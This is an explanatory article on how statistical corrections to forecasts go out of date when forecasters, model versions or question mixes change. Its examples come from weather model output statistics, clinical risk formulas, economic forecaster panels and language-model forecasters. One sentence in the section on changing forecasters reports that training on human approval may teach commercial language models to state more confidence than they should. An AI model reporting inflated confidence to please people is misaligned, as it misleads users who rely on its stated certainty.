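# How quickly corrections to forecasts go out of date when the forecasters change

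## What a forecast correction does and how it goes out of date

A forecast correction is a rule that uses a forecaster's track record to improve its raw predictions. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) give an example in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*. Suppose a forecaster has often announced a 75% chance of rain, and it rained on 85% of those days. The next time the forecaster announces 75%, the better forecast is 85%.

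Corrections are easy to make because they work without anyone knowing why the forecaster errs. Weather services apply them to computer models, and researchers apply them to averages of many people's guesses and to the probabilities that language models give. Not knowing the cause also makes corrections fragile, because the rule only records a pattern in one forecaster's errors over one period. If the forecaster improves or is replaced, the rule still adds ten points to every 75%, and nothing in it shows that it is out of date. How soon a correction goes out of date depends on what changes and by how much.

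A rule that converts a raw probability into a corrected one is usually called a correction map or calibration map.

### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

A forecaster is well calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the separate skill of distinguishing events that will happen from those that will not. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

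Medical risk formulas can also be almost equal in discrimination but differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two formulas that British doctors have used to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Discrimination was measured as the chance that a patient who went on to develop the disease had received a higher risk estimate than a patient who did not. In a test on 2 million patients, it was 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors had treated everyone above a 20% risk, they would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using NICE Framingham, against 110 using QRISK2.

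A correction map can repair a fault like NICE Framingham's, because the fault is in the size of the predicted risks, not their order. If the map is increasing, a patient with a higher raw risk still has a higher corrected risk, so discrimination does not change. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), correcting the probabilities of seven language models reduced the calibration error but hardly changed the ranking.

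The standard overall mark is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If events that receive the forecast f in fact happen with frequency q, a little algebra gives the score to expect:

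expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows q. The second is the penalty for poor calibration, the only part that a correction map can shrink. The formula also shows why *Probability calibration*, a guide that accompanies the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that a lower Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration, since it can come from better discrimination.

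Expected calibration error measures only calibration. The analyst sorts forecasts into groups of similar size (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap in each group between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller groups. The result is easy to read but can mislead. It depends on where the analyst draws the group boundaries, and a forecaster who announces 30% every morning gets a perfect zero if the event happens on 30% of days. For these reasons, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as graders, relied mainly on the Brier score and a similar score, log loss, and used expected calibration error as a secondary check.

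### Fitting the map

To build a correction map, an analyst collects past forecasts whose outcomes are known, sorts them into groups, and plots the observed frequency in each group against the average forecast. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If not, the analyst draws a curve through them and uses it as the map.

The choice of curve matters. The most common one, which John Platt published in 1999, is Platt scaling. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.85, 90% becomes 2.20, and 30% becomes −0.85. The scale has no ends, so an analyst can stretch or shift forecasts on it without ever producing a probability above 100%. Platt scaling is a straight line on that scale:

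corrected log-odds = a + b × raw log-odds

The slope b corrects forecasts that are too timid or too bold. A slope above 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards 50%. The intercept a raises or lowers all the forecasts, which helps when a forecaster's probabilities are generally too low or too high. With a = 0 and b = 1, the forecasts don't change. Many papers swap the two letters. Logistic regression, a routine statistical method, finds the values of a and b that make the known outcomes most probable.

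A correction with only two parameters cannot fix every kind of error. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) examines a system in which several language-model agents deliberate over a question. Its forecasts were sound in the low and middle range but too high on the "yes" side, and a straight line could lower the high forecasts only by making the others worse. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases, so it can correct different ranges of forecasts by different amounts. However, it needs more data, because with few outcomes it fits chance patterns in the record. scikit-learn recommends it only above roughly 1,000 samples, a figure that goes back to *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005).

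The analyst also has to test the map on forecasts that were not used to fit it, since any curve looks good on the points it was fitted to. One way is to fit the map on half of the record and correct the other half. The study of the seven language models did this, but presented the result as a limit on what correction could achieve, not as a method for use, because its map relied on known answers to questions of the same kind as those it corrected. A working forecaster does not have those answers yet. In real use, the analyst has to fit the map on earlier forecasts and assume that the old habit persists.

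### One rule, three crowds

Suppose a crowd's average forecasts are too close to 50%, as crowd averages often are because each member has only part of the evidence. Suppose also that the correct slope for this crowd is 1.73, with an intercept of 0. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, applied this slope (the square root of 3) to that system's forecasts. If the crowd forecasts 70%, its log-odds are 0.85. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.47, which is a probability of 81%. Because the slope is correct for this crowd, such events happen 81% of the time, and the correction lowers the expected Brier score on these questions from about 0.165 to 0.152.

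Now a well-calibrated crowd replaces the old one. When it forecasts 70%, the events happen 70% of the time, and its expected score is 0.210. The old rule still turns 70% into 81%, which raises the score to about 0.223. This loss equals the earlier gain, about 0.013, because the rule moves the forecast by the same eleven points in both cases. The expected score worsens by the square of the distance between the forecast and the true frequency.

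A third crowd lies between the two, with a correct slope of 1.4. The table gives the expected Brier score for each crowd's 70% forecasts.

| Correct slope for the crowd | How often its 70% events happen | No correction | Old rule (slope 1.73) | Newly fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 81% | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 1.4 | 77% | 0.184 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 0.210 | 0.223 | 0.210 |

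For the crowd with slope 1.4, the old rule overshoots, and a newly fitted map would beat it, but the old rule is still better than no correction. A correction map is stale when it scores worse on current forecasts than a map fitted to them would. A stale map is harmful when it scores worse than no correction at all. The old rule is stale for the crowd with slope 1.4 and harmful for the calibrated crowd. For forecasts of 70%, which the old rule moves to 81%, it becomes harmful when the true frequency drops below the midpoint between 70% and 81%, which corresponds to a correct slope of about 1.34.

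A correction fitted on a different collection of questions still improved the language-model system's forecasts, but only about half as much as one fitted on questions from the same set. On 498 questions, the uncorrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.1071 when fitted on the other questions in the same set, and to 0.1104 when fitted on the different collection.

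Other corrections lose more of their value. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025) studied corrections to models that predict how a molecule will behave in laboratory tests. Correction gave better results in only 4 of 7 tests of one type and 4 of 8 of another, and it worked less well the more the new molecules differed from those used to fit it.

Without correction, the calibrated crowd scores 0.210 and the timid crowd 0.165. The calibrated crowd's score is worse because the events it rates at 70% are less certain than those the timid crowd rates at 70%, not because its forecasts need correcting. To judge a correction map, the analyst therefore has to score the same forecasts with and without it.

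### What can change

**The forecaster can change.** Members of a crowd leave and others join, or a company replaces one version of a model with the next. The new crowd or model has different tendencies, as in the example above.

The same people may forecast differently under different rewards. Forecasters scored with the Brier score get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. In a contest that pays only the winner, a bold forecast has a better chance of finishing first than an honest one. Rewards may also affect the confidence that language models report. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, note that developers train commercial models partly on human approval, and that if people prefer assured answers, this training may teach the models to report more confidence than they should.

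**Which questions people ask.** This change is the least obvious, because the forecaster stays the same and only the questions differ. Risk formulas in medicine show it most clearly, because a published formula stays fixed. Van Calster and colleagues describe a formula for coronary artery disease that researchers built on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Another team then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had the disease. The formula's risks were too high there, even though the disease was more common, and they were also too extreme: the correct slope was 0.63, which on its own turns a risk of 80% into 71%. The passage of time can have the same effect as a change of place. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* calls this calibration drift and gives the example of EuroSCORE, a formula for the risks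 of heart surgery, which soon went out of date because patients' outcomes improved so fast.

A change in the questions can look exactly like a change in the forecaster. Michael and colleagues asked eleven language models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. They took the real chance from official life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, they stated 80.5%, while the real figure was 92.0%. The same models were far too confident on the hard version and not confident enough on the easy one because their stated chances rose less than the real chances as the margin widened.

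Suppose somebody tracks these models on a mixture of the two versions, with four easy questions for every hard one. On average, the models look underconfident by about 4 points. If the mixture changes to four hard questions for every easy one, they look overconfident by about 17 points. The models have not changed, but anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that they had become overconfident. A map that had been raising their confidence would now move it in the wrong direction.

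Gupta and Ramdas simulated an extreme case. They trained a model on the first 1,000 of 6,000 data points and then left it unchanged. The true relation between input and outcome also stayed fixed, and only the inputs drifted. The model was right on 88% of its training data but only 23.6% of the last 500 points, much worse than a coin flip, because the inputs had moved into a region with little training data. They also ran one simulation in which the overall frequency of the event drifted and another in which the relation itself did. The model's forecasts went wrong in those too, so you can't tell from bad forecasts alone which of the three has changed.

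The evidence on language models is similar. The researchers who used deliberating agents fitted Platt scaling to one set of questions and got a slope of 0.562 and an intercept of −0.508, which together turn 70% into 49%. When they fitted it to the same system on a second set, the slope and intercept were substantially different. One partial remedy is to let the correction depend on a question's source. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses one slope for all questions and a separate offset for each of nine sources. This helps only with sources for which outcomes already exist.

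Medical statisticians have a more precise way to separate a formula's faults from a change in patients. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* calculates how well a formula would separate the sick from the healthy among the new patients if the formula were entirely correct, and compares this with how well it actually does. Any shortfall is attributed to the formula, and the rest of the change in performance to the mix of patients. But the calculation needs the formula and every patient's measurements, while most records of human forecasts contain only a question, a probability and an outcome. If the forecasters and the questions changed in the same month, separating the two effects requires the old and new forecasters to have answered some of the same questions.

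## Weather forecasts: when the physical model is upgraded

A weather service can test a new computer model on past weather, for example by running it from last winter's starting conditions and comparing its forecasts with what happened. New human forecasters can rarely be tested on their predecessors' questions in this way. Weather services have corrected computer forecasts statistically since the late 1960s and have replaced the underlying models many times since then, so they have the longest record of corrections going out of date.

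### Model output statistics

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air in each box will change. Its forecasts for a particular place have regular errors. For example, the model gives the ground under each box a single height. If a weather station stands in a valley well below that height, the model's temperature for the station is too low on most days, because air is usually colder higher up.

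Glahn and Lowry described the standard correction in 1972, under the name model output statistics, or MOS. An analyst collects the model's past forecasts for one station, pairs them with what the station measured, and fits a linear regression:

observed value = b + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₙXₙ

The Xs are mostly numbers from the model, such as its forecast temperature and wind. *MDL Postprocessing Data Needs, Techniques, and Skill*, by Veenhuis, Rudack and colleagues, describes the version that the US National Weather Service runs, which also uses recent measurements, geography and climate. With a single X, the equation has one slope and one intercept, like Platt scaling, but it works on degrees or wind speeds instead of log-odds. The equations are usually specific to a station, a season and a lead time, which is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for. So the American system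 had 9 million equations in 2016, and it produced 75 million forecasts a day.

An upgrade to the physical model changes the raw forecasts, but the regression that corrects them keeps its old coefficients. Suppose the model puts the ground 300 metres above a valley station. Temperature falls by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so the raw forecasts are about 2 °C too cold, and the regression adds 2 °C. Then the service moves to a finer grid, which puts the ground only 100 metres above the station. The raw forecasts are now about 0.7 °C too cold, but the old equation still adds 2 °C, so the corrected forecasts are 1.3 °C too warm. They are less accurate than they were before the upgrade, and less accurate than the new raw forecasts.

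Upgrades of this size are common. The German weather service changed how its high-resolution model takes in observations in March 2017, made the grid finer in May 2018 and replaced the model in February 2021. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose global model many national services use, refined its grid from about 18 km to about 9 km on 27 June 2023 and also changed the physics that affects rainfall. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) therefore treats the ECMWF model as a benchmark that changed between 2020 and 2025, and recommends that later work name the model's version.

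### Recomputing the past

The most thorough remedy is to recompute forecasts for past dates with the current model. With enough of these reforecasts, an analyst can fit the correction equations as if that model had always been in use.

Veenhuis and colleagues tested how many years of reforecasts are enough, using a 30-year archive from an American model. They fitted equations on 15, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 years of it and tested them on 13 years of independent forecasts. Three to five years were enough for temperature, wind speed and type of precipitation, so they concluded that each major model change requires that many years of reforecasts, though they warn that other quantities may differ.

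Producing reforecasts takes a lot of computing and storage. *Correcting for model changes in statistical postprocessing* (Demaeyer and Vannitsem, 2020) reports that ECMWF and the US service each produce hundreds a week. Refitting the corrections also takes staff time. The American system for airports issues a forecast every hour, and each of the 24 hourly cycles needs primary and backup equations for two seasons, or 96 sets in all. But reforecasts supply examples of rare events, such as severe storms, that a few months of new forecasts can't.

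Simpler corrections need much less data. The National Blend of Models, an American product that combines several models, needed only 30 days after a major change, compared with three to five years for Model Output Statistics (MOS). It needs less because it recalculates only each model's average errors instead of estimating a long equation.

### Phasing in the new model

Canada's weather service does without reforecasts by using an updateable system, which keeps the old model's data and gradually replaces it with data from the new model.

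In linear regression, the coefficients depend only on the sums of squares and products of the variables, so the service stores these sums for more than 700 places and adds the latest forecasts and measurements every day. When the model changes, the service starts a new set of sums. About once a week, it combines the old and new sets, giving each case from the new model more weight, and recalculates the coefficients.

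Data from the new model enter the correction equations once there are about 30 cases, and data from the old model drop out once there are 300 to 350. Each station adds one case a day for each daily run of the model, and the warm and cold halves of the year have separate equations, so the old data are not fully replaced until the second year.

On 11 September 2001 the service introduced a version of its regional model with a new treatment of the land surface. It had run the new version alongside the old one for about six weeks, producing about 35 cases. The equations used on the first day combined these with several hundred cases from nearly three years of the old version. For precipitation, each new case could count for at most 1.6 ordinary ones in an effective sample of 300, so the 35 new cases would have made up less than a fifth of the total.

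The service then compared forecasts with measurements at 222 stations over three weeks. The new model's raw temperatures were too cold. The corrected temperatures were too warm, but by less. As in the valley example, they overshot because the outdated equations were still based mostly on the old model, whose errors had been larger. For wind speed 18 hours ahead, the corrected forecasts fell in the right category 53% of the time and the raw ones 39%. Three weeks is a short test, but an earlier trial on a major model change in 1998 had also gone well, with wind the most sensitive to mixing old and new data.

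A related method is to keep all the data and add a version flag, a variable that is 0 before the upgrade and 1 after it. The regression then estimates the average shift caused by the upgrade, and estimates everything else from both periods. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020), a review, lists such flags among the remedies. In a linear equation, a flag on its own changes only the intercept, so it can't account for a change in how strongly errors grow with the forecast temperature.

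### Using only the last few weeks

Another option is to remove the old model's forecasts from the training data as quickly as possible. In 2005 Gneiting and colleagues proposed refitting the correction every day on only the most recent weeks of data. For temperature, windows of 30 to 45 days worked best. The method needs no archive of older forecasts, and a 40-day window contains no forecasts from the old model 40 days after an upgrade.

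Australia's Bureau of Meteorology corrects its forecasts using data from the previous 30 days, as Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*. One step fits a calibration map for each threshold, such as a given temperature, to the past month's forecast probabilities. A month is enough because the system pools data from thousands of places.

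A window of recent forecasts is older when the forecasts reach further ahead, because a forecast can't be checked until the day it predicts. The latest ten-day forecast that can be checked today was issued ten days ago. Trotta and colleagues suggest this lag as one reason the errors left after correction drifted as the lead time grew.

### A test across the European upgrade of 2016

Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, tested whether discarding older data improves forecast corrections. They used nine years of ECMWF temperature forecasts, from 8 March 2010 to 7 March 2019, made 12 to 72 hours ahead for 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Five stations were in plains, five in mountain foreland and five in the mountains.

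These were ensemble forecasts. ECMWF runs its model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the results indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The correction turns the ensemble's average m and its standard deviation s into a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

μ = β₀ + β₁m

log σ = γ₀ + γ₁s

So there were four coefficients to estimate for each station and lead time. Lang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the data and fitting them:

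- The sliding window used the latest 40 days.
- The regularized window used the same 40 days but started from yesterday's coefficients and took only one step towards the new best fit, so the coefficients could not jump.
- The extended window added, from each earlier year, the 81 days centred on the same calendar date. With four years of history, that gave the regression around 300 days.
- The smooth model used four full years and let the coefficients vary gradually with the day of the year. The researchers fitted it once for each test period and did not update it.

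On 8 March 2016 ECMWF made the grid of its ensemble finer. Lang and colleagues chose this upgrade because it changed the height of the ground in the model, and so probably the temperature errors. They expected other changes over the years studied to matter less for temperature. They set up three tests, one before the upgrade, one starting on the day of the upgrade and one starting two years later.

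The score was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. For each possible value, it squares the difference between the forecast probability that the temperature will stay below that value and the outcome (1 if it did, 0 if it didn't), then adds up the squares. Lower scores are better. The table compares the 40-day window with the two schemes that used several years of data.

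| Test period | Data behind the multi-year schemes | Plains and foreland | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 to March 2016 | Old version only | Better than the 40-day window | Better, with the largest gains |
| March 2016 to March 2018 | Old version only for the smooth model; the extended window gradually took in the new version | Better, by about as much as before | No better |
| March 2018 to March 2019 | Both versions | Better, by slightly less | Better again, by about as much as before the upgrade |

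Overall, the multi-year schemes scored about 3 to 5% better than the 40-day window by the median. The regularized window helped a little in the plains and the foreland but did worse than the plain window in the mountains.

In the middle row, the smooth model used no data from the new version and went two years without an update. In the plains and the foreland, it still beat a correction that was refitted every day. In the mountains, it lost this advantage, and its results varied more than those of the other schemes.

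### Why the old data won

Forty days is little data for estimating four coefficients, especially because neighbouring days tend to have similar weather. One unusual cold spell can change the coefficients a lot, and they jump back when it leaves the window. At Hamburg the ensemble's average needed hardly any correction at any time of year, yet the 40-day coefficients swung widely, so those swings were noise. The extended window also included days from the same season in earlier years, whereas a 40-day window in October consists largely of September days.

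Whether data from before an upgrade is still useful depends on how much the upgrade changed the model's typical error. Suppose a simplified correction only adds a fixed number of degrees, and the daily errors scatter by 2.5 °C around their average. An average over 40 independent days since the upgrade has an expected squared error of 2.5²/40, or about 0.16. For 300 days from before the upgrade, the figure is about 0.02, plus d² if the upgrade shifted the typical error by d degrees. The 300 old days therefore give the better correction as long as d is below about 0.37 °C, which corresponds to a change of 57 metres in the model's ground height.

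A finer grid barely changes the model's ground height in flat country, but can change it by hundreds of metres in the Alps, where a single grid box can cover both a valley and a ridge. This would explain why the advantage of old data disappeared only at the mountain stations, and why it returned once the multi-year schemes had two years of data from the new version.

The test covered one upgrade, one quantity and 15 stations, and Lang and colleagues caution that other upgrades or models may behave differently. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (Primo, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary tests at 170 German stations, in which a simple regression did better with data from the latest model version alone than with a longer record and version flags. This is consistent with the result of Lang and colleagues, because old data add little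 once the new version has supplied enough data for a simple equation. The latest version in the wind gust study had been running for about a year and a half, which gave the regression some 585 days per station, while Lang and colleagues compared several years of data with 40 days.

Neural networks have many more coefficients to fit, and Primo and colleagues got slightly better results by training them on longer records that crossed model changes, with flags to mark the versions. This held even after the German weather service replaced its whole model in 2021. However, giving the network the station's latest wind measurements made more difference in the first hours of the forecast than years of extra data did.

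### Calculating the effect of an upgrade

Demaeyer and Vannitsem tried to avoid waiting for new data or running reforecasts. They reasoned that because a model's developers know exactly what they changed, it should be possible to calculate how the correction must change.

They used a correction with one slope and one intercept, both of which depend only on averages:

slope = (standard deviation of the observations) / (standard deviation of the forecasts)

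intercept = (mean of the observations) − slope × (mean of the forecasts)

Suppose the real temperature has a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 5, while the model's forecasts have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. The correction then has a slope of 1.25 and an intercept of 0. After an upgrade, the forecasts have a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 4.8, so the correct slope is now 1.04 and the intercept 0.1. The old correction would turn the average forecast of 9.5 into 11.9, nearly two degrees too warm, when the raw forecast was only half a degree too cold.

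To update the rule, then, an analyst needs only the new model's mean and standard deviation. Demaeyer and Vannitsem estimate these without running the new model:

1. They write the upgrade as a small extra term in the old model's equations.
2. They take the old model's past forecasts and calculate, with a simplified linear version of the equations, how far the extra term would have pushed each forecast off its path.
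3. They average these displacements to get the new mean and standard deviation, and put them into the two formulas.

The mathematics comes from response theory, a branch of physics that deals with how the averages of a system react to a small disturbance.

They tested the method on two simplified systems. The first was a pair of random processes simple enough to solve on paper, and the method gave the exact answer. The second was a small model of the atmosphere with two layers and 20 variables. One copy of this model represented reality. Another, with the wrong value for friction or for cooling, represented the old forecast model, and a third, with a value closer to the true one, represented the upgrade.

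The old correction failed completely on the upgraded model, even though the change was small. Up to about four days ahead, the recalculated correction did almost as well as one fitted to a large set of forecasts from the upgraded model. Beyond that, a few extreme displacements dominated the averages and the estimates became unreliable. This mattered little, because at that range even the best correction no longer improved the forecasts.

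The old correction seems to fail much worse here than anything Lang and colleagues found at real stations. This is probably because the small model had only one fault and the upgrade reduced it, so the whole correction was out of date. At a real station, much of the error comes from local features that an upgrade does not change.

In the same small model, about 20 reforecasts gave an equally good correction with less computation, and Demaeyer and Vannitsem concede that their method can't really compete with that. Their method also requires a linear version of the forecast model and an upgrade that developers can write as a formula. A finer grid, like the one introduced in 2016, would be hard to write as a formula because it adds variables that the old model did not have. Demaeyer and Vannitsem leave open whether a working weather service could use the method.

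### Corrections for AI weather models

In the past few years weather services have begun to use AI weather models, which are neural networks that learn how the atmosphere develops from decades of past weather rather than solving the equations of physics. ECMWF has run one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), as a regular service since 25 February 2025, and added an ensemble version on 1 July 2025.

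AI models also have systematic errors, but not always the same ones as physical models. Their maps are often smoother, because their training rewards forecasts near the middle of the range of possible outcomes. AIFS also has a coarser grid than ECMWF's physical model.

Correction methods developed for physical models work on AI models with little or no change. Trotta and colleagues ran the Australian correction system on AIFS without altering any setting and checked the results at 569 stations over about 16 weeks in 2024. Forecasts of temperature, dew point and wind improved by about as much as those from ECMWF's physical models. In some cases the corrected forecast was as accurate as a raw forecast made a few days closer to the event.

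Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared wind speed forecasts from ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles at 9,246 stations worldwide from July to November 2025. Before correction, the physics-based forecasts were substantially better at every lead time. Correction improved both ensembles and removed much of the difference, leaving the physics-based one significantly better mostly at short lead times.

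One month of data can be enough to fit a useful correction. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) used data from October 2024 to fit corrections to British temperature forecasts, then tested them from November to January. The corrections improved the AI ensemble about as much as a physical one. They still worked after the season changed, but the model did not change during the test.

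In all three studies, however, the researchers fitted the AI model's correction to the AI model's own forecasts. The Australian system does this automatically because it refits on each model's last 30 days. The studies reused the correction procedure with new coefficients, so they don't show that a correction fitted to a physical model would work on an AI model.

*How to systematically develop an effective AI-based bias correction model?* (2025) describes a correction network built for ECMWF forecasts. Plugging it into FourCastNet, an AI weather model, improved the forecasts by about 10%. This would be evidence that a correction can transfer directly between models only if the network kept the coefficients it had learned from ECMWF's forecasts. The paper gives a better reason to keep an out-of-date correction, which is that it may be a good starting point for training the next one. Adapting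 a network trained on temperature to wind and pressure took under 20 minutes, 85% less time than training from scratch.

### Carrying a correction to the next version

There is better evidence on moving a correction from one version of a physical model to the next. If this worked, developers would not have to refit the correction at every upgrade. *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (2023) tests a neural correction on forecasts from later ECMWF model versions than those it was trained on. One of the later versions had more vertical levels.

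The longest gap between training a correction and testing it is in *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (Cooper, Nath and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a neural network on data from 2018 to 2021 to correct ECMWF's rain forecasts, and meteorologists in the region now use the system every day. The main test ran from June 2023 to June 2024, and 26 days into it ECMWF halved its grid spacing. A further test, from September 2024 to September 2025, included the upgrade of 12 November 2024, which changed the spread of the ensemble. The researchers did not retrain the network for either upgrade.

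The correction was probably stale, but it still helped a great deal. In the main test, the raw forecasts of daily rainfall became worse after two to three days than a benchmark that gives the usual range of rainfall for the time of year. The corrected forecasts stayed better than the benchmark for all seven days tested. Cooper and colleagues expect that refitting on the current version would improve the results further, and they regard the measured gains as a probable lower bound. ECMWF's rain forecasts for the region have a large and persistent fault, too much drizzle and too little heavy rain, which a finer grid did not remove.

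An upgrade can also make a correction unusable. ECMWF replaced one of the network's inputs, a measure of the energy available for storms, with a more physically consistent version that was not in the training data. The team had to retrain the network with a substitute input, and its accuracy stayed the same. Training takes one to three days on a single graphics processor, so refitting was less of an obstacle than it is for a system with millions of equations.

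There is hardly any record yet of what happens when an AI weather model is upgraded. Kocsis and Baran had only five months of forecasts to work with, because the ensemble version of AIFS had just replaced an experimental version with a different design. Reforecasts, which recompute forecasts for past dates, should be an easy way to cover several years, since Kocsis and Baran report that AIFS is about ten times faster than the physical model and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy.

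An AI model's reforecast for a date in its training data is likely to be more accurate than its forecasts of new weather, so a correction fitted to such reforecasts would be too weak. Cooper and colleagues faced a similar problem in choosing a test period, which had to lie outside the training data of the AI models they were comparing. They left out AIFS because no full year outside its training data was available. An upgraded physical model can be rerun over the last 20 years, but an AI model's reforecasts reflect its accuracy on new weather only for dates after its training data ended.

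## Professional economic forecasters: changing panels and changing incentives

Economists can't produce reforecasts as a weather model can, and a quarterly survey yields only four outcomes a year. By the time there are enough outcomes to fit a correction, many of the forecasters have left. Even when they stay, their reasons to forecast high or low can change quickly, as they did for American stock analysts when regulators rewrote the rules between 2000 and 2003.

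### Too few forecasts from each forecaster

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. Every quarter it asks economists from universities and private firms to predict American growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, counted who answered between 1992 and 2006. They found that 140 people took part, but only about 34 in any one quarter. Four quarters later, about 9 of those 34 did not answer, and about 10 others did, either for the first time or after skipping a year. In 2004 the survey's staff considered following a fixed group who had answered every survey since early 1999, but found that nobody had.

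To choose the best weight for each forecaster, an analyst has to estimate how large that person's errors are and how closely they move with everyone else's. For 34 forecasters, that means estimating 34 variances and 561 covariances, and 15 years of quarterly surveys supply at most 60 data points for each. If two forecasters never answered the same survey, the data contain no information about their covariance. A newcomer has no record, so the analyst can't even fit a correction with one slope and one intercept.

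Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, compared the plain average with other ways of combining forecasts when forecasters join and leave a panel. They tried following whoever had the best record so far, weighting forecasters by past accuracy, and weighting them by how often each had beaten each of the others. They also tried regressions that estimate a weight for every forecaster, with variants that pull the weights towards equality or fill in missing forecasts by statistical estimation.

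Their own proposal ignores individual records and corrects only the average:

corrected forecast = α + β × (average forecast)

There are only two numbers to estimate, and a forecaster who has answered only once still counts towards the average. The intercept α captures the forecasters' combined bias, however unevenly it is spread among them.

Capistrán and Timmermann simulated panels of 20 forecasters with 50 past outcomes. When the plain average was the best possible forecast, correcting it raised the mean squared error by 4%, while estimating a weight for each person raised it by 79%. When the average needed rescaling, the correction lowered the error by 25%, but the individual weights still raised it by 25%. These panels had no missing forecasts. With realistic gaps in participation, they had to use the plain average instead of the regressions in about a third of periods, because too few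 people had long enough records in common.

Corrections did less well on real survey data. Capistrán and Timmermann used forecasts of 14 economic variables, starting with 30 quarters of data and adding each new quarter as it came. Weighting each forecaster separately did consistently worse than taking the plain average. The best method corrected the average only when past data showed a bias clear enough to justify two extra parameters. It beat the plain average for about half the variables, including consumer prices and the interest rate on Treasury bills.

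In slides on an earlier version of the work, Capistrán and Timmermann (2007) also looked at how much history to use, comparing a correction fitted on all past inflation forecasts with one fitted on the last 30 quarters. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a forecast error, for forecasts scored against early official figures.

| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
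|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Average corrected on all past data | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Average corrected on the last 30 quarters | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Forecaster with the best record so far | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| Regression with a weight for each forecaster | 2.92 | 1.21 |

The 30-quarter correction's advantage over the plain average was statistically significant for forecasts four quarters ahead, but could easily be chance for forecasts one quarter ahead. The gap between the two corrections is small for a test of 74 overlapping forecasts, but it is in the same direction at both horizons. The window of 30 quarters, or seven and a half years, is far longer than the 40-day windows that weather services use, because the survey produces so little data.

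A correction to the average forecast can still go out of date when the panel changes. Suppose every forecaster sees the same signal and adds independent noise. Capistrán and Timmermann show that the best slope on the average forecast is then N/(N + r), where N is the number of forecasters and r is the variance of one person's noise divided by the variance of the signal. If r is 5, the slope is 0.67 for a panel of 10 and 0.89 for a panel of 40, since a larger panel averages away more of the noise. An analyst who kept the slope from the small panel would shrink the larger panel's average too much, even if the newcomers were as skilled as the old members. Real forecasters share many of their errors, so the effect is probably weaker for them.

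McAlinn (2020), in *Bayesian updating rules for entry and exit of forecast*, offers rules for updating the weights in a combined forecast as individual forecasts come and go, and notes that almost nothing in the large literature on combining forecasts deals with this problem.

### Whose view is the average?

When the panel changes, its average forecast can move even if nobody has changed their mind. Engelberg and colleagues give an example with four forecasters. Two expect inflation of 4% and two expect 2%, so the average is 3%. Next quarter their views are unchanged, but one of the low forecasters doesn't reply, and the average rises to 3.3%. If one of the high forecasters had been absent instead, it would have fallen to 2.7%.

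In February 2008 the Philadelphia Fed reported that the average forecast for growth that quarter had dropped from 2.2% to 0.7% in three months. Of the 50 people who answered, 42 had also answered the previous survey, and six others had answered only the previous one. Much of the drop was surely real, since the economy was weakening, but the two averages alone can't show how much came from the change in respondents.

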